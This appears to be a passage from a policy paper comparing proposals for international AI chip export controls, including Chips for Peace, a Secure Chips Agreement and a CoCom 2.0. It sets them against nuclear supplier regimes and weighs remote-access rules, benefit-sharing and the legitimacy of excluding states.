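*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) offered more to countries that make no chips. Members would regulate their most capable AI systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe ones, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept the terms could join. The benefits might include subsidised access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, or cash.

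O'Keefe wanted the countries likely to receive these benefits to be "in the driver's seat" when members defined them, and to help shape the whole package from the start. None of the older groups gave importing states such a role in shaping its guidelines. A central organisation would issue safety standards, members would write them into national law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. Expelled members would lose access to chips and models.

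Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" in which the participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless an international AI agency had found it compliant with safety rules. The states would get there in four phases:

1. Give each chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.
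2. Document who is responsible for each chip at every stage, and check the records by random audits.
3. Require security features in the chips themselves, such as a way to confirm their location.
4. Withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

Belfield compares the agreement with Article III of the NPT. But Article III.2 requires safeguards only on the exported goods, whereas he would judge the buyer's whole system of AI regulation. His condition is closer to the nuclear group's 1992 full-scope safeguards rule, from which members exempted India. A chip group would probably face similar requests for exemptions from countries that its leading members wanted as partners.

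Two other proposals would go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training. Parties could buy chips with a presumption of approval, while non-parties could buy neither chips nor chipmaking equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines Wassenaar-style lists with limits on how many chips each class of buyer may receive, based on safety, geopolitics and development needs. Those limits would be quotas, like the Diffusion Rule's ceilings, but a poor country could argue that it needed a larger one.

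Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* (2026) makes the most recent and narrowest proposal, a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan that would begin with chipmaking equipment. Including Taiwan would fill a gap, since it does not belong to Wassenaar.

The group would rely on two bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026. The STRIDE Act would require the State Department to seek common controls with allies. Under the MATCH Act, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to the equipment exports of allies that failed to align their controls within 240 days, so membership would be only partly voluntary. The Dutch cabinet objected that applying American rules in this way would infringe Dutch sovereignty.

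According to Just Security, one benefit of the group would be that Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies no longer compete with Chinese firms for ASML's machines. Another would be that it restrains China's production of the ordinary chips used in cars and refrigerators. An excluded state could cite both points to support the cartel charge, because the members' companies would gain from a rival's exclusion.

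The table compares the four proposals that set out their membership and terms most fully.

| | Wolf and Weinstein (2022) | O'Keefe (2024) | Belfield (2025) | Just Security (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Allied "techno-democracies" | Democratic allies first, then most states that accept the terms | Chip-producing states and others that meet the agency's rules | Six makers of chips and equipment |
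| Decisions | Joint, no voting rule given | Negotiated standards, with checks on powerful members | States act on the agency's findings, no voting rule given | Joint, no voting rule given |
| Published texts | A common statement and a charter | Common safety standards | The agency's safety rules | Not specified |
| Offer to outsiders | None described | Membership, with a share of the benefits | Chips, once the agency finds the state compliant | None |
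| After a refusal | No procedure | No procedure for outsiders | Participating states "can reassess" if the state complies | No procedure |

Under Belfield's agreement, a refused state would know which rules it had to meet, and an agency, rather than the sellers, would assess it. That is more than the nuclear group offers India or Pakistan. But the participating states would not have to reassess, and Belfield provides no appeal against the agency's finding. O'Keefe's procedures for restraining powerful members protect only other members.

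### How chips differ from nuclear goods

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent for controlling AI chips. The comparison is strongest on the number of sellers, because chips have fewer. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item that the nuclear group controls, compared with one to three companies at many steps in the AI chip supply chain. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of governments could run an effective group.

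This concentration makes a refusal close to final for the buyer. The chemical works that could not buy vacuum pumps in Country A could approach a manufacturer in Country B, but a chipmaker that needs an EUV machine can only go to ASML. Belfield cites the high margins of these near-monopolies as evidence that competitors struggle to enter the market. The companies earned those margins without a supplier group, but governments that control a monopolist's exports have more power over buyers than nuclear suppliers usually do.

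The comparison between chips and uranium is less exact. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that chips do the processing and data is the material they process. In nuclear terms, a chip is more like a centrifuge. Chips are also harder for customs officers to detect because they are not radioactive. A developer can also publish a trained model's weights, which has no obvious nuclear parallel. An excluded state can then download the model without importing the chips that trained it, although it still needs computing power to run it.

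#### Ageing and stockpiles

Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within years or even months. Buyers must keep buying to stay competitive, so suppliers can apply pressure quickly by stopping sales. Suppliers can also cut off nuclear fuel, as India found at Tarapur, but a state can store uranium for years without it losing value.

Because chips become outdated quickly, a mistaken refusal also does more harm. If a group took two years to review an honest buyer's case, the buyer would gain permission to buy chips that its competitors were already replacing. The group would also have to revise its list often, since a threshold that catches only the best chips today will soon catch ordinary ones.

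Chipmaking equipment lasts longer than chips. According to Just Security, Chinese firms rushed to buy older lithography machines between the 2023 deal with the Dutch and Japanese and the extension of Dutch controls in September 2024. By exposing each layer several times, they have since made more advanced chips than these machines could otherwise produce. This supports treating equipment more strictly than chips, as the draft superintelligence treaty does.

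#### Renting chips from abroad

Rimjhim Singh reported in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected a quarter of China's AI computing capacity to come from remote access to chips in foreign data centres by the end of 2026. A group that controlled only shipments would not cover this access.

The United States acted on the problem alone in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will provide a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts using them this way. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil,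 Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, even though Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration.

Most countries with reactors buy enrichment as a service instead of building their own plants. Suppliers prefer this because the buyer never acquires the technology and suppliers can stop deliveries. A chip group could likewise rent outsiders computing power through the cloud instead of selling them chips. But a cloud provider may know little about what its customer is computing, whereas the inspectors who follow reactor fuel know its enrichment level. The buyer would also depend on a service that the supplier could switch off at any time.

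#### Civilian uses and the missing treaty

O'Keefe says the most glaring difference between AI chips and highly enriched uranium is that chips have a much wider range of harmless uses. This makes licensing harder. Officers can ask whether a chemical plant really needs pumps of a certain quality, but almost any data centre can give a plausible civilian reason for wanting more chips, and its operators can switch the chips to another use without moving them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the resulting gap in chip controls, which depend on verifying use after the sale but provide no means of doing so.

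Belfield would limit the burden by controlling very few chips. He and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips were fewer than one in a hundred high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Such narrow controls would spare makers of phones and cars, but not a university or hospital that wants to run large AI models, because it needs the chips that the group would control.

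A suppliers' group could also protect civilian buyers by approving companies instead of countries. The American Validated End User programme, which began in 2007 and first covered China, allows approved companies to receive certain goods without individual licences if they accept monitoring and limits on use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats it as a precedent for selling chips on safety conditions. A laboratory in an excluded state could then qualify without waiting for its government to meet the group's terms.

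Like buyers of missiles and conventional arms, chip importers have no equivalent of Article IV. Even with Article IV, the balance between controls and peaceful uses of nuclear technology has long been contentious, as Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) observe in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*. O'Keefe and Belfield both propose a similar bargain for chips, with access in return for regulation. Belfield's AI agency would have a mandate to promote access and benefit-sharing as well as monitor compliance.

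### Would openness help evaders or slow the group down?

One security objection to publishing thresholds is that companies can design chips to fall just below them, as Nvidia did with the H20. But those chips are legal and less capable, which is what a threshold is meant to achieve. Exporters also have to know the rules to follow them, so a secret threshold would mainly catch companies that were trying to comply.

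A stronger version of the objection is that advance warning lets buyers stockpile before a control starts. But the American, Dutch and Japanese governments never published their understanding of January 2023, and the press still reported it within days. Chinese firms had time to buy lithography machines because the Dutch took more than a year and a half to control the older models. The remedy is to shorten the delay before controls start. The MTCR's founders announced their group and its rules on the same day, and the American rule on remote access was due to take effect three days after its release.

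Explaining refusals is riskier. If a group told a buyer that it suspected a particular intermediary of smuggling, the smugglers would learn which company to replace. That is a good reason to withhold some evidence, but not every refusal depends on intelligence. Under Belfield's agreement, a government might be refused because it had no law requiring safety tests, and telling it so would not help smugglers.

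Technical checks could also reduce the need for secrecy, because they can be hard to cheat even for a buyer who knows how they work. To confirm a chip's location, for example, a server could send it a coded challenge and time the reply, which would take longer if the chip were farther away than its owner claims. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such checks would withstand a well-resourced adversary.

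Critics of the existing groups also want faster decisions, and might fear that consulting outsiders would add delay. But Wolf and Weinstein blame the delays mainly on the consensus rule, which gives vetoes to members, not to outsiders who can only comment. The Commerce Department put its remote-access rule into force first and invited comments until 19 January 2027. A chip group could do the same, provided its members reconsidered the rule afterwards. Otherwise, the comments would achieve no more than the questions at a Wassenaar briefing.

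### Can an exclusive group be legitimate?

Other critics think better procedures would not be enough. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI from everyone outside a small club of American allies. A writer in China-US Focus notes that Wolf and Weinstein's group would include only states aligned with the United States. On this view, a few rich countries would decide who may develop a technology useful in nearly every field, and publishing their criteria would not give anyone else a say. China has proposed in the UN that exporters and importers negotiate common lists.

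Belfield acknowledges that critics could say his agreement unfairly divides states, as they say of the NPT, and that Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits. He replies that the American controls already affect the whole world and will last. His agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain access, which he says the existing controls do not.

This reply has weakened since he wrote it in September 2024. The United States has authorised large chip sales to companies in both Gulf states and opened case-by-case licensing for some sales to China, without requiring any of the three governments to join an international safety regime. Belfield's agreement could therefore set stricter conditions for them than bargaining with Washington. His argument remains stronger for countries with little to offer in a bilateral deal, because a published test they could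 pass would help them more than the right to negotiate.

O'Keefe's answer is to share more and admit more states. JOLT Digest, published at Harvard Law School, objects that recipients might take the technology without giving anything in return, or use it against the United States. O'Keefe anticipated part of this objection, warning against benefits that a country could keep after breaking its commitments, such as chips or model weights. Access to a hosted model is safer for the supplier, who can end it, but less valuable to the recipient for the same reason. O'Keefe concedes that some in the Global South already think the IAEA's benefit-sharing has fallen short.

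The benefits suppliers offer also depend on what the suppliers want. The think tank CNAS (2025) advised the American government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". A country that wanted medical or farming software might welcome this support, but one that wanted to train its own models could fairly see it as a substitute for what it had asked for. Developing countries have similarly received briefings when they wanted a say in the nuclear rules.

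Exclusion might also fail to achieve its purpose if excluded states learned to make their own chips. JOLT Digest warns that they could then form rival coalitions. O'Keefe expects that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his framework unless the framework admitted China. Belfield thinks self-sufficiency is years or decades away, but his proposed agreement would give excluded states an incentive to pursue it.

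The superintelligence treaty would put China and the United States together at the head of a coalition, which would remove the objection that the group is an American club. This arrangement would not satisfy smaller importers, because the two sellers would follow the same rule and importers could no longer play them off against each other. Kissinger's plan to end "competition in safeguards" put nuclear importers in the same position in 1974.

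A small suppliers' group could let refused buyers ask for reasons and a review without giving every importer a veto. The reviewer could require members to reconsider a refusal but would have no power to order the sale. Defenders of a small group can argue that giving everyone a vote would bring back the deadlock that led the allies to act outside Wassenaar. This is a good argument against importer vetoes, but it does not justify denying refused buyers reasons or a review.
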